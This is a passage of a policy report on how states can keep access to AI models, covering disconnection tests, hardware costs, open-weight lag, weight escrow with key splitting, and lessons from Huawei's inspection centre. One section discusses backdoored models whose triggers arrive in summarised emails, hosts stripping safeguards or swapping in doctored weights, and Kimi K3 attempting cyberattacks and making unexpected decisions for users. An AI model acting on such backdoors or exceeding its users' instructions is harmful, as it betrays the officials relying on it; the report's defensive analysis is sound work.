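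| Keys | State may hold the keys to its data | State holds the keys to its data, supplier controls those to the weights | State holds all of them |
| Updates | Company installs them | Supplier prepares them, state decides when to install them | State chooses among published versions |
| Administrator rights | Company's staff | State or its contractor, within the supplier's limits | State |
| Integrity | No better | No better, unless the supplier allows inspection | Better, because the state can run white-box tests |
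| Consistency | Little better | Better between updates | Much better |
| Continuity | Better against cable faults, not against legal orders | Better, until a licence or certificate expires | Much better for the stored version |

The supplier of a closed model can't secretly switch officials to a weaker one if the model runs on a disconnected system. But it could still give one country a special version. Two states that buy the same product could check for this by comparing the hashes of their installation files, if the supplier agrees to send both the same files.

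An order like the one in June would stop the supplier from providing updates or support, and the contract might then require the state to switch the model off. The state can find out in advance whether the machines would keep running if it left them on.

### The disconnection test

To test whether it could keep running the model without the supplier, the state cuts every outside connection for several weeks and records what stops working. The supplier's staff leave the building, as they would probably have to in a real cut-off, and nobody phones the supplier for help. Officials keep using the model for their normal work.

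The test has to be long because many systems allow a grace period. According to Microsoft's documentation, the ordinary, connected version of Azure Local must contact Microsoft at least once every 30 days. If it doesn't, existing virtual machines keep running but administrators can't create new ones. A three-week test would not reveal this restriction.

| What may stop | Why a short test misses it | How to find it |
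|---|---|---|
| Licence checks | The system tolerates a few weeks of silence, or checks only when it starts | Stay disconnected beyond the longest grace period, then restart every machine |
| Certificates, which machines use to identify one another | Many last for months | List the expiry dates, and move the clocks forward on a spare system |
| Downloads | Running machines already have their files | Rebuild a server from blank disks |
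| Security updates | Nothing stops, but known flaws accumulate | Bring in an update on a physical drive and install it |
| Support | Nobody needs it until something breaks | Have local staff repair a deliberate fault |

An open-weight model can fail this test too, usually because of the software around it. vLLM is an open-source program for running models on servers. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says that, at launch, only its ready-made software packages worked, because the model needed several components that were still in pre-release. A ministry that had saved the weights but not the packages would have had no easy way to run the model. The suggested command for starting the model also lets code that comes with it run on the ministry's machines. This code is ordinary software, so the ministry's programmers can read it, and they should do so before storing it with the weights.

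A state can't run the test alone on a sovereign cloud region, because the company controls the connections. The state could write a supervised disconnection into the contract before signing.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Moonshot stores most of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters at four bits each. Eight bits make a byte, so the minimum size is

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

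The published files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud company Spheron. In this format, every group of 32 weights shares an extra eight-bit number that sets their scale, which brings the total to about 1.49 terabytes. Most of the remaining space is taken up by parts of the network that the developer keeps at higher precision. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists these parts. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model's successor, is the same size.

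The chips' fast memory has to hold all of this, plus temporary data for every conversation in progress. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes of this memory, and according to vLLM, the model barely fits. Running it on the older B200 takes 16 chips. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more chips, which run the model more efficiently because very fast links join them. Eight B300s are therefore enough to run the model, but they are a poor way to serve a large ministry.

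Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a cabinet, or rack, of 72 linked chips, meets the recommendation. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) put its price at just under $5 million, based on recent purchase orders. Installing it in a data centre that can already supply 140 kilowatts and liquid cooling brings the cost to about $5.7 million, and running it costs another $240,000 to $410,000 a year, for a five-year total of between $7 million and $8 million. Morgan Stanley estimates that a rack of the next generation, Vera Rubin, costs $7.8 million before installation, according to PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148*.

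Renting may cost as much as owning or more. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) gives $2.26 to $3.00 per chip-hour for similar chips. At those rates, renting 72 chips all year would cost $1.4 million to $1.9 million, compared with about $1.4 million to $1.5 million a year for owning the rack. But a ministry that works only office hours uses its rack for about a quarter of the week. It could fill some of the remaining hours with translation, document processing and its own tests of the model.

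Staff may cost more than hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the national capacity to test, adapt and operate AI systems costs tens of millions of dollars a year.

A single rack is also a single point of failure. According to CNAS, Iranian strikes on the United Arab Emirates disabled two of Amazon's three data centres in the region, while Emirati rules on keeping data in the country limited the use of backups abroad. A second rack in another city would bring the five-year cost to roughly $15 million. The weights are much easier to back up, since they fit on an ordinary two-terabyte drive that the state could keep in an embassy.

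### How many officials one rack can serve

Published speeds can make hardware seem able to serve far more users than it can. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* (2026) measured 8,047 tokens per second per chip on the GB300 rack, with each user receiving 50 tokens a second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 161 users per chip, or more than 11,000 at once on a rack, but the 8,047 includes tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. The test replays long sessions in which AI agents write software, and each step sends the model nearly the same text as the step before. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that the system could reuse stored results for more than 95% of that text.

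Tests that count simultaneous users are a better guide. The cloud company CoreWeave ran up to 32 simultaneous agent users on 16 GB300 chips. A 72-chip rack would hold four such groups, so it could support at least 128 agents at a time. If each official has an agent working for half the day, the rack could serve about 250 officials.

Ordinary chat is lighter work. In a test by the technology company OpenZeka, one eight-chip server handled 64 short chats at once, at about 28 tokens per second each. Nine groups of eight chips would handle 576. If each official asks a question every 20 minutes, and each answer uses 2,000 tokens, including the reasoning that Kimi K3 always does first, an answer takes about 71 seconds. Each official is then using the model about 6% of the time, so the rack could serve roughly 9,700 people. Because officials don't spread their questions evenly over the day and often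 attach long documents, 5,000 would be a safer planning figure.

Speed also depends on the details of the installation. When the cloud company Lambda sent 32 simultaneous requests with long inputs to 16 of the older B200 chips, each user received about nine tokens a second, and a 2,048-token answer took nearly four minutes.

At 5,000 officials per rack, a civil service of half a million would need 100 racks, which would cost about $570 million to buy and install. Most states would do better to buy a few racks for sensitive work and use foreign services for the rest. If those services stopped, the state would have to ration access to its own racks, so it should decide beforehand who would get priority.

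### How far behind open models are

An open-weight model's lag is usually measured by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* applied this method to an index of general ability and found that the gap shrank from nearly ten months around the end of 2024 to 2–3.5 months by mid-2026. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

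Other measures give longer lags. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a gap of six to seven months in cyber security. That summer, Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* suggests that open models keep up better on short exercises than on long, multi-step attacks.

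Kimi K3 showed the same weakness in July, when the British and American institutes tested it together (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In one test, the model had to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the best of them finished six or seven times out of ten. In another test, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did not gain it in any.

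These results overstate what a foreign ministry would give up by using Kimi K3, because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which stay on in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. That may help a government team test its own networks, but criminals can download the same model.

Moonshot AI also admits two weaknesses in Kimi K3 that matter to a ministry keeping it as a fallback. The model may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are unclear, and its answers can become very unstable if it takes over a session that another model began. After a cut-off, officials should therefore restart unfinished tasks rather than have Kimi K3 continue them.

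### Why stored weights age

A stored model run with the same software and settings will behave in 2031 as it does today, apart from small rounding differences.

A model kept on the state's own hardware becomes outdated. It can't take account of laws passed after its training unless officials supply the text, and it falls further behind the newest models. If the state's supply of new models were cut off, a fallback that started three months behind would be 27 months behind after two years, assuming that progress elsewhere continued at the same pace. That gap matters little for summarising letters but a great deal for defending a power grid against attackers who have newer models.

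The software around the model goes out of date faster than the weights. Epoch AI found that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 per attack, before users had received the fixes. A state can't expect its operating systems and web tools to stay safe if it doesn't update them for five years, even on a separate network, because people still carry files in.

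Old chips also become less useful for new models. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* found that Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H200 chips that trained South Korea's A.X K1, runs Kimi K3 poorly, largely because nobody has written the specialised code it needs. A state with good engineers might be able to write that code itself, but it would still use much more electricity for the same work than with newer chips, since NVIDIA measured up to 80 times as much work per megawatt from the GB300 as from the H200 on this model.

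### Imported chips

Critics of sovereign AI can fairly say that running a model domestically only replaces dependence on a foreign service with dependence on foreign hardware. The United States already requires licences for many exports of advanced chips.

The state also gains time, because a service can end within hours, as Anthropic's did in June, but an export ban doesn't disable chips that are already installed. If 5% of a state's chips failed each year and it couldn't buy replacements, it would still have 77% of them after five years (0.95⁵). In practice, a failed cable or cooling pump may stop many chips at once, so the state should buy spare parts along with the rack. Chatham House similarly thinks that domestic data centres bring partial gains in sovereignty even when the components come from abroad.

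A future chip might stop working unless it regularly reports its location to its manufacturer. The state could detect this requirement with the disconnection test if the test lasted longer than the interval between reports.

### A backdoor on a disconnected system

Moving a backdoored model to the state's own machines leaves the backdoor in place. A trigger can still arrive in an email or web page that an official gives the model to summarise. A coding assistant on an isolated network can also still write flawed software that the state later installs elsewhere.

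Isolation does limit the damage. A model without an outside connection can't send documents to its maker, and an attacker abroad can't try one trigger after another and watch the results. The state can also record everything the model reads and writes, and run the same inputs through another model if officials become suspicious.

The state also takes on risks that the supplier used to manage. NIST (2026) points out that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards. A disloyal administrator could do this, or replace the weights with a doctored copy. The ministry should therefore require two people to approve any change, and store the correct hash of the weights where neither of them can alter it.

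### Restrictions on open models

Producer states may also limit which open models reach other countries. Woodward and Rogoyski write that in July 2026, reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models led an association to protest on behalf of 179 founders and companies. It wanted rules based on what a model can do and how people use it, not on whether its weights are public. In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese open models a security risk. They recommended barring such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American ones, The Record reported.

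Measures like these would bind American companies first, but they would also affect other countries. A contractor that also works for the US government might refuse to maintain a Chinese model in a foreign ministry, and American websites might have to stop distributing it. The US government could also ask an ally to give up Chinese models in return for access to American ones. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China as part of its partnership with the United States.

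The United States also has an interest in supplying open-weight models abroad. CNAS wants Washington's export programme to offer American ones to the governments that care most about local control, partly because those governments will otherwise choose Chinese models. China might restrict its own releases, as its draft export controls of October would allow.

Restrictions threaten only future models. A state can reduce that danger by downloading each good release on the day it appears, with its licence and all the software it needs. Moonshot AI wrote its own licence for Kimi K3 rather than use a standard open-source one, so the ministry's lawyers should read it before officials depend on the model. Keeping a Mistral or American model alongside the Chinese one would cost little more than another drive and the staff time to test it.

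## Depositing model weights with a third party

A state can store an open-weight model itself, but it needs the supplier's consent to store a closed one. Weight escrow is a possible compromise. The supplier would deposit the weights with a third party, who would release them to the state if the supplier stopped providing the service. Businesses have long made similar arrangements for ordinary software.

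### How software escrow works

*What is Software Escrow?* (2026), a guide from Escode, which sells the service, describes an agreement between three parties: a developer who deposits the source code, a client who depends on the software, and an independent agent who keeps the code in a vault. The agent releases the code only after an agreed event, such as the developer's insolvency, the end of support, or a material breach of contract.

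The client has to ask for the deposit. According to Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?*, a page from another seller, the agent then notifies the developer and allows time for a dispute before releasing it. The client does not own the released material but has the right to use it to keep its own system running.

A deposit can turn out to be useless, so escrow agents also sell verification. Codekeeper's cheapest level uses automated scans to confirm that the required files are present and undamaged. The middle level also tracks how the deposit changes over time. At the highest level, engineers try to rebuild the system from the deposit in an isolated environment and run it. A state should insist on the rebuild, because a complete set of undamaged files may still rely on something that exists only on the supplier's machines.

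### Microsoft's backup code in Switzerland

In April 2025, Microsoft made European governments a similar promise about its cloud. It had pledged to fight any suspension order in court, and said European partners would keep services going if it were "required by a court to suspend services". It would store backup copies of its code "in a secure repository in Switzerland" and give the partners the legal rights to use them if needed. It also promised to hire an independent auditor to check its commitments to Europe.

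The Stack's *Rattled Microsoft promises EU cloud contingency plans* pointed out that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, did not specify which code he meant. The announcement does not mention model weights. No court was involved in the order that stopped Fable 5 in June 2026. Read literally, Microsoft's promise would allow the code to be used only after the company had challenged such an order in court and lost.

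A later agreement covers that situation better, but for fewer customers. Microsoft signed it in November 2025 with Delos Cloud, the German software company SAP's subsidiary for public-sector cloud services in Germany. SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft* (2025) says the agreement applies if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud services in Europe. Techzine's *SAP strengthens European digital resilience with cloud alliances* reports that Delos could then use the necessary Microsoft code to keep serving affected customers, but that its own cloud was still under construction. Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025) identifies those customers as Delos's government clients. TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running* calls the agreement a memorandum of understanding, which is often less binding than a contract,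 but also reports that Delos has gained legal rights to the code.

It is unclear whether the Swiss copies exist yet. In February 2026, a Microsoft page for Swiss customers still said the company "will store" them (Microsoft, 2026). *One year on*, by two Microsoft executives (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), reported in April that the court pledge was now in government contracts and that the Delos partnership had begun, but did not mention the repository. In October, Microsoft announced that customers could keep the master key to their data on their own hardware (Stanciuc, 2026, *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*). This gives customers more control over their data but doesn't give them Microsoft's software.

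### What AI escrow products cover

Several companies now sell escrow for AI. Escode says its service can protect model weights. The Stanford CodeX TechIndex lists Registrasoft, a Madrid company that takes deposits of AI models and manages their release. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* gives the example of Builder.ai, once valued at $1.5 billion, whose insolvency in 2025 left customers to work out how to keep their apps running.

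These products mainly suit customers of small AI companies. A company that builds a tax assistant on Claude can deposit its prompts, workflows and settings, but it can't deposit Claude's weights, because it doesn't have them. By December 2026, no frontier developer had publicly agreed to deposit a closed model's weights for a foreign state, and none of these products offered such a deposit.

### What the supplier would deposit

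For a frontier model, the deposit would have to contain everything that turns a customer's request into an answer.

| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights | There is no model to run |
| Serving software, with every package it relies on | The state has the weights but can't run them |
| Tokenizer, the program that turns text into numbered tokens | The model reads and writes gibberish |
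| Filters, which are often separate models | The model answers requests that the service would have blocked |
| System prompt, routing rules and settings | The model behaves differently from the one officials know |
| Instructions, and sample prompts with their expected answers | Staff can't tell whether they have installed it correctly |

The supplier could keep its training data and methods, since nobody needs them to run the model. But if its own service runs on chips the state can't buy, it would have to prepare a version of the serving software for the deposit that works on chips the state can buy.

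### Checking the deposit before sealing it

The files have to be checked before they are encrypted, because afterwards nobody can tell whether they contain the right model. The supplier would bring them to a secure room with machines that have no outside connection. The escrow agent's engineers would install the model there using only the deposited files, without help from the supplier's staff.

The engineers would then give the deposited model a random sample of requests that state officials had recently sent to the live service, and compare the answers. The supplier shouldn't see the sample before it delivers the files. If the live service offers attestation, the engineers can also compare its hash of the weights with the hash of the deposited file, which could reveal a difference too small to show in the answers.

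When the model has passed, a machine in the room encrypts the files and calculates a hash of the encrypted version. Anyone who stores a copy can recalculate the hash every month to confirm that the copy is undamaged. Renting 72 chips for a day, enough for a model the size of Kimi K3, would cost about $5,000 at recent prices. The engineers and security would cost more.

### Splitting the key among five holders

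If one agent held the key, a single bribe or court order could determine what happened to the model. Secret sharing, a standard method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, reduces this risk by dividing the key into shares so that a chosen number of holders must cooperate to use it.

Suppose the key is the number 42 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The machine picks a curve that passes through 42 at x = 0, such as

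y = 42 + 5x + 3x²

where 5 and 3 are random. It gives the holders the values of y at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 50, 64, 84, 110 and 142. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work back to the key. The first three would calculate 3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42. Two holders can't do this, because for every possible key there is a curve that fits their two points. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing at all.)

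Suppose Norway wants the weights of an American model deposited, with shares held by five parties: the supplier, an American bank, the Norwegian government, a Swiss escrow company and a court registry in Singapore. The number of shares needed to open the deposit determines which groups of holders can misuse it and which can block its release.

| Shares needed | To open the deposit without good reason, Norway needs | To block a release, the United States needs |
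|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | One other holder | Both American holders, the Swiss and the Singaporeans |
| 3 of 5 | Two other holders | Both American holders and one of the other two foreign ones |
| 4 of 5 | Three other holders, at least one of them American | Both American holders |

If a release required four of the five holders, an American order could block it, while a threshold of two would be unlikely to satisfy the supplier. With a threshold of three, Norway could still get the model after Washington ordered both American holders to refuse, but only if the Swiss and Singaporean holders both cooperated. If each has an independent 90% chance of cooperating, Norway has an 81% chance of getting the model (0.9²).

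Norway could improve its chances by adding a sixth holder, say in Brazil, and still requiring three shares. It would then need any two of the three other foreign holders, which raises the chance to 97%. But an improper release would also become easier. If Norway had a 5% chance of corrupting each of these holders, its chance of corrupting at least two would rise from 0.25% to about 0.7%. Both calculations assume that the holders decide independently.

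The holders should test the shares before anyone leaves the room. There are only ten ways to choose three holders from five, so the machine can check that each combination opens the file.

### Release conditions and updates

The ordinary release events were designed for cases where the supplier fails. Codekeeper suggests adding others for AI, including price rises above an agreed limit, a lasting fall in performance, and withdrawal of a model without enough time to switch. A state would also add loss of access under a government order.

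The best release conditions are ones the key holders can observe themselves. "The service has refused every Norwegian government account for 14 days" is much harder to dispute than "the supplier has breached its duties". But the combined waiting periods can last longer than the cut-off itself. The June cut-off lasted from 12 June to 1 July. With a 14-day condition and a week for disputes, the holders would have released the model on 3 July, two days after access returned. A shorter wait would have helped in June, but an ordinary outage might then trigger a release. The state would still need a fallback for the first few weeks.

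Safety recalls are harder to handle because a supplier might withdraw a model after discovering something dangerous, in which case the holders should not release copies. The American government gave a safety reason for the June cut-off, and the holders would have had no good way to judge it. One solution is for the holders to release the previous version when the current one is under a safety order. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout the cut-off, so this rule would at least have been consistent with the government's stated concern.

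The supplier would make a new deposit for each major version, and the contract could require that deposit before officials move to the new version. Codekeeper updates its deposits automatically every day, but that wouldn't work for a sealed file that engineers have to test and several holders have to lock. The agent could check the deposit during the weeks the state needs to test the new model anyway. The holders should keep the old deposit until the new one has passed.

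### Export law and orders to refuse

The producer state could forbid the deposit. Woodward and Rogoyski cite legal commentators who saw the June order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model, rather than shipments of chips or transfers of weights. A deposit in Oslo would transfer the weights, so blocking it would be a less novel use of Washington's powers. China's draft controls on deploying restricted models overseas might also cover a deposit of a closed Chinese model.

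Encryption may help a little, because American export rules exempt some encrypted technology stored abroad, but the exemption probably doesn't cover a file whose key several foreign parties share. Giving someone the key so they can read controlled technology would still require the same permission as giving them the technology.

A state could therefore ask for one licence that covers both the deposit and a later release. If Washington refused, the state would at least learn this years before a crisis. If Washington agreed, it could later revoke the licence, but by then the file and enough of the shares would be outside its territory. Washington could punish the people who released the model but might not be able to stop them.

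Even a foreign holder might give in to Washington under threat of punishment. According to Microsoft's page for Swiss customers, the CLOUD Act, an American law on access to stored data, applies to any company with minimum contacts with the US economy. It isn't an export law, but it shows why a Swiss escrow company with American clients might hesitate to defy Washington. A court registry has less American business to lose, but its government might still give in, so Norway should choose holders from countries in different alliances, as with audit teams.

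The United States seems to want similar protection for itself. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that emerging federal procurement standards require irrevocable rights for the government to use the AI it buys. Norway could cite these standards when it asks for the same rights. But the US government can enforce such a right in its own courts against an American company, while Norway would be trying to enforce it against the wishes of the company's government.

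### What a deposit offers a thief

Suppliers would object that every extra copy of the weights gives thieves another chance to steal them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a study by Nevo and colleagues to argue that securing weights against the most capable states could take many years. It suggests keeping weights in only a few places, and escrow would add at least one more.

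The supplier's own copies are probably easier to steal than a sealed deposit, though, because its machines have to read the weights to answer customers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that even the most advanced protected hardware depends on dozens of components, any one of which could expose the weights if an attacker compromised it. A thief who copied the sealed file would still need shares from three holders in different countries.

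The risk of theft is greater while the weights are readable, during the check and after a release. Several states could reduce the risk during the check by sharing a deposit, as they might share an audit. After a release, the state would face the same spies who were already trying to steal the weights from the supplier, probably with fewer specialists to stop them. A thief could also remove the safeguards, since many of them are in the weights.

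### Keeping the file at home and the key abroad

The state could store the encrypted file in its own data centre and leave most of the shares of the decryption key abroad. After a release, the holders would only have to send their shares, which are short enough to read over the telephone. Nobody would have to move terabytes across a border during a crisis, and the state could install the hardware in advance.

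*DICOMPUTE* (2026), a proposal for running AI models across several organisations' machines, argues that a locally hosted model gives a state less sovereignty if it needs foreign authentication or key escrow to operate. That objection is fair for a system that has to contact a foreign server every day, but it applies less to a sealed fallback, which needs the key once and can then run without outside help. Until it receives the key, however, the state can't read the file and can't be certain it ever will.

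### Release for inference only

A supplier might accept escrow more readily if a release let the state run the model without reading the weights. The key holders would send their shares to protected hardware in the state's data centre, and that hardware would decrypt the model inside the processor. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that such hardware could support verifiable commitments about how a model is deployed and who can access it.

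This time, the supplier would have to worry about physical attacks, because the state would own the building. But if the hardware had to contact its American manufacturer before accepting the key, the US government could block the release with an order to that manufacturer. The state should therefore rehearse the whole release with the machines disconnected, using a harmless model in place of the real one.

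The supplier could also build a lock into the model. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes methods that reduce a model's accuracy to near-random guessing unless the user has an access key. But adapting a locked model to new work often breaks the lock. A supplier would probably forbid the state from training the model further, so the state could teach the model about new laws or improve its Norwegian only through the prompt. The state's analysts would also need the supplier's permission to run white-box tests for backdoors.

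### How long the released model would stay useful

Suppliers seldom publish the size of their closed models, so the state would also learn from the test installation how many chips it would need to run the model if the weights were released.

Open-weight models would soon overtake a model released from deposit. If the best of them are about three months behind the frontier, they would catch up with a brand-new deposit in about three months, and with a two-month-old deposit in about one. The deposit's advantage would last longer in cyber security, where open models are further behind. The state would be paying for racks, engineers and five key holders to gain a few months' advantage over models it could download for free.

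A supplier might agree more easily to deposit an older model, because it would have less to lose. But that model might already be no better than open models. Leicht suggests another fallback: European allies could keep a developer such as Mistral as a joint reserve. Leicht accepts that the developer's models would be behind the frontier, but it could keep improving them during a long cut-off.

A deposit would be worth more if China stopped releasing its best models openly, because the state would have fewer alternatives to download. It would also help a state whose systems depend on one model. A tax authority that has spent a year testing its procedures with Claude could keep using the same version while it prepared to switch, even if a newer open model scored just as well.

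## What inspections of telecom equipment and other connected products showed

Inspection rooms, joint auditors and sealed deposits for frontier models are still mostly proposals. But buyers of telecom equipment, cipher machines and electric buses have long had to decide whether to trust foreign technology, and some took the products apart to help them decide.

### The Huawei centre in Banbury

In November 2010, the Chinese company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. The laboratory examined the equipment that Huawei sold to British phone and broadband operators. Huawei owned and funded it and employed its inspectors.

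The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes how Britain tried to keep Huawei from influencing the centre's inspection results. The centre's 38 staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and four recruits who failed the vetting in 2017 and 2018 had to leave. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior managers. From 2014, the head of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre chaired the Oversight Board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. The Board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say.

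The British government paid the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check every year whether Huawei's headquarters had interfered with the inspections. The firm never reported a major concern, but its audits did not cover the quality of the technical work or who could get into the building and its computers.

The inspectors had Huawei's source code and hardware, and they built copies of the operators' networks to test. They normally reported a flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough, they could delay giving Huawei the details while the operators protected themselves, and the inspectors did this in 2019.

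### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

The Board advised the government in its *2016 Annual Report* that the risks from Huawei's equipment had been "sufficiently mitigated", but in its *Annual Report 2018* it could offer "only limited assurance" of this.

One reason was that the inspectors had been working with incomplete code. A team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the parts needed for features that British operators had bought, perhaps because Huawei thought the rest was irrelevant. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017, and the centre found that every new package contained more code than the old one. The inspectors had therefore reached their reassuring verdict of 2016 without seeing all the code.

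The other reasons were Huawei's poor engineering and the difficulty of showing that the code inspected in Banbury was the same as the code running in the network. The verdict did not become favourable again, although the centre was doing more work and Huawei was fixing many individual faults.

| Year of work | Products evaluated | Builds matched to their source code | The Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
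| 2017 | 27 | 1 | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | No more validated | Limited assurance, no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | 8 | Limited assurance, limited progress |
| 2020 | 24, during the pandemic | 8 | Faults fixed, but no overall improvement in quality |

Repairs were slow even when everyone agreed on the problem. In September 2017, British officials found that many Huawei circuit boards used an old operating system that would soon lose its normal support. At the start of 2021, a quarter of the affected boards still needed fixing.

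### Binary equivalence

A compiler turns source code, which programmers can read, into a binary, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. The inspectors mainly read source code, while British networks ran binaries that Huawei had compiled in China. If Huawei had compiled them from different source code, a clean inspection would have revealed very little about the software running on those networks.

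The obvious check is to compile the inspected source code and compare the result with the binary the company ships. The two may differ, but the inspectors must be able to explain every difference. This is called binary equivalence, and a well-run software company can demonstrate it routinely.

Huawei could not reliably reproduce its binaries from source code. Some of its compilers were so old that their makers had stopped supporting them, and some could produce different binaries from the same source code. The computers it used for compiling contained leftovers from earlier jobs, and the centre could not easily recreate many of these computers' setups. When a binary failed to match, the inspectors had no simple way to tell whether the cause was tampering or a disorderly build process.

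The centre first tried to establish binary equivalence in 2011. By the 2018 report it had succeeded with one product, but British operators couldn't install that version because it depended on other software versions they didn't have. According to the *Annual Report 2020* (2020), the centre had matched eight builds by the end of 2019, each through a special project. Huawei also supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four British operators, so the centre had to examine each separately.

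### What the inspectors found in the code

The clearest figures come from a 4G base station. Inspectors found 70 full copies of OpenSSL in its software, from four versions, and 304 partial copies from 14 versions. OpenSSL is a free program that many products use to encrypt network traffic, and one up-to-date copy is usually enough. A later release had only six full copies and 17 partial ones, but it still seemed to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006, which an attacker could have looked up.

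The inspectors also counted how often the software used unsafe functions for handling memory. Such functions don't check that data will fit in the space set aside for it, which can let an attacker overwrite other parts of the program. Huawei's own rules banned these functions, but the software on one board that handled traffic from outside used them often.

| Type of function | Uses of safe versions | Uses of unsafe versions | Unsafe share |
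|---|---|---|---|
| Copying blocks of memory | Over 5,000 | Over 600 | 11% |
| Copying text | Over 1,400 | Over 400 | 22% |
| Formatting text | Over 2,000 | Almost 200 | 9% |

Some lines of code redefined the name of a safe function so that it called an unsafe one. Anyone searching the source code for banned functions would have missed these. The Board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

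The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects. Huawei (2019) overstated this finding when it announced that the report confirmed there were no backdoors in its technology, because the NCSC's conclusion covered only the defects that the centre had found. Anyone who knows about an accidental flaw, including a government, can use it, and a supplier that wanted secret access could deliberately leave one in place. An inspector who found the flaw would have great difficulty proving that the supplier had left it there on purpose.

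### Why Britain removed Huawei anyway

In January 2020, Britain decided to allow Huawei a limited role in its 5G networks, partly because of the centre's work. On 15 May, the United States tightened its sanctions to stop foreign factories from using American technology to make chips for Huawei. Two months later, Britain told its operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The UK government later made these instructions binding on 35 operators, according to its *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022).

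The American sanctions weakened the inspection. Huawei was replacing American parts with ones unfamiliar to the centre, which expected to need much more work on hardware to be equally confident in the new products. According to the *Annual Report 2021* (2021), the NCSC changed its advice because it feared it could no longer give enough assurance about some of these products. The centre was also on the American trade blacklist because it was part of Huawei UK, and this delayed some of its purchases of testing tools. In November 2020, Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre to a separate company to keep it running.

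RUSI's *The UK's New Way on Huawei* attributes the reversal more to the sanctions' effect on supply than to any rethink of technical security, and Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei's overall security practices* gives a similar account. The sanctions probably do explain the timing. But the United States had been pressing its allies to exclude Huawei for some time, and Britain's relations with China were getting worse, so it is hard to separate the technical reasons from the political ones.

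Ten years of inspection had not settled whether Britain could trust Huawei. IT World Canada noted that the Board did not address the allegation that Chinese law could force the company to help China's intelligence agencies. Inspecting the code could not have settled the question of trust anyway, because Huawei could have written a harmful update later.

The centre was still useful. It reported several hundred flaws and other issues to operators in 2018 alone, and the NCSC learned enough about the equipment to direct repairs in an emergency. But the centre was never fully independent. In 2021, the Board complained that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. AI auditors could face the same problem.

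### Reading rooms for source code

Microsoft began showing governments the source code of Windows in 2003 and later opened centres where they could read it, in cities including Brussels, Singapore and Beijing. The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky opened its first such centre in Zurich in 2018, a year after the US government ordered federal agencies to remove the company's products.

Visitors could read the code on the company's computers, but they could not change it or take a copy home to study with their own tools. This matters because Windows has roughly 50 million lines of code. At 1,000 lines an hour, one person would need 50,000 hours, or about 28 working years, to read it once.

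Kaspersky also let visitors compile its software and compare the result with the version it distributed, which addressed a problem Huawei had long failed to solve. But antivirus software has deep access to a computer and receives updates many times a day. The United States banned sales of Kaspersky's software in 2024 after rejecting the company's proposals for independent checks. It objected mainly that the Russian government could direct the company, and nobody can disprove that by reading code.

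### Crypto AG

In 1970, the CIA and West Germany's BND secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. The BND left in the early 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018. The *Washington Post*, the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television revealed the purchase in 2020, using internal histories of the operation.

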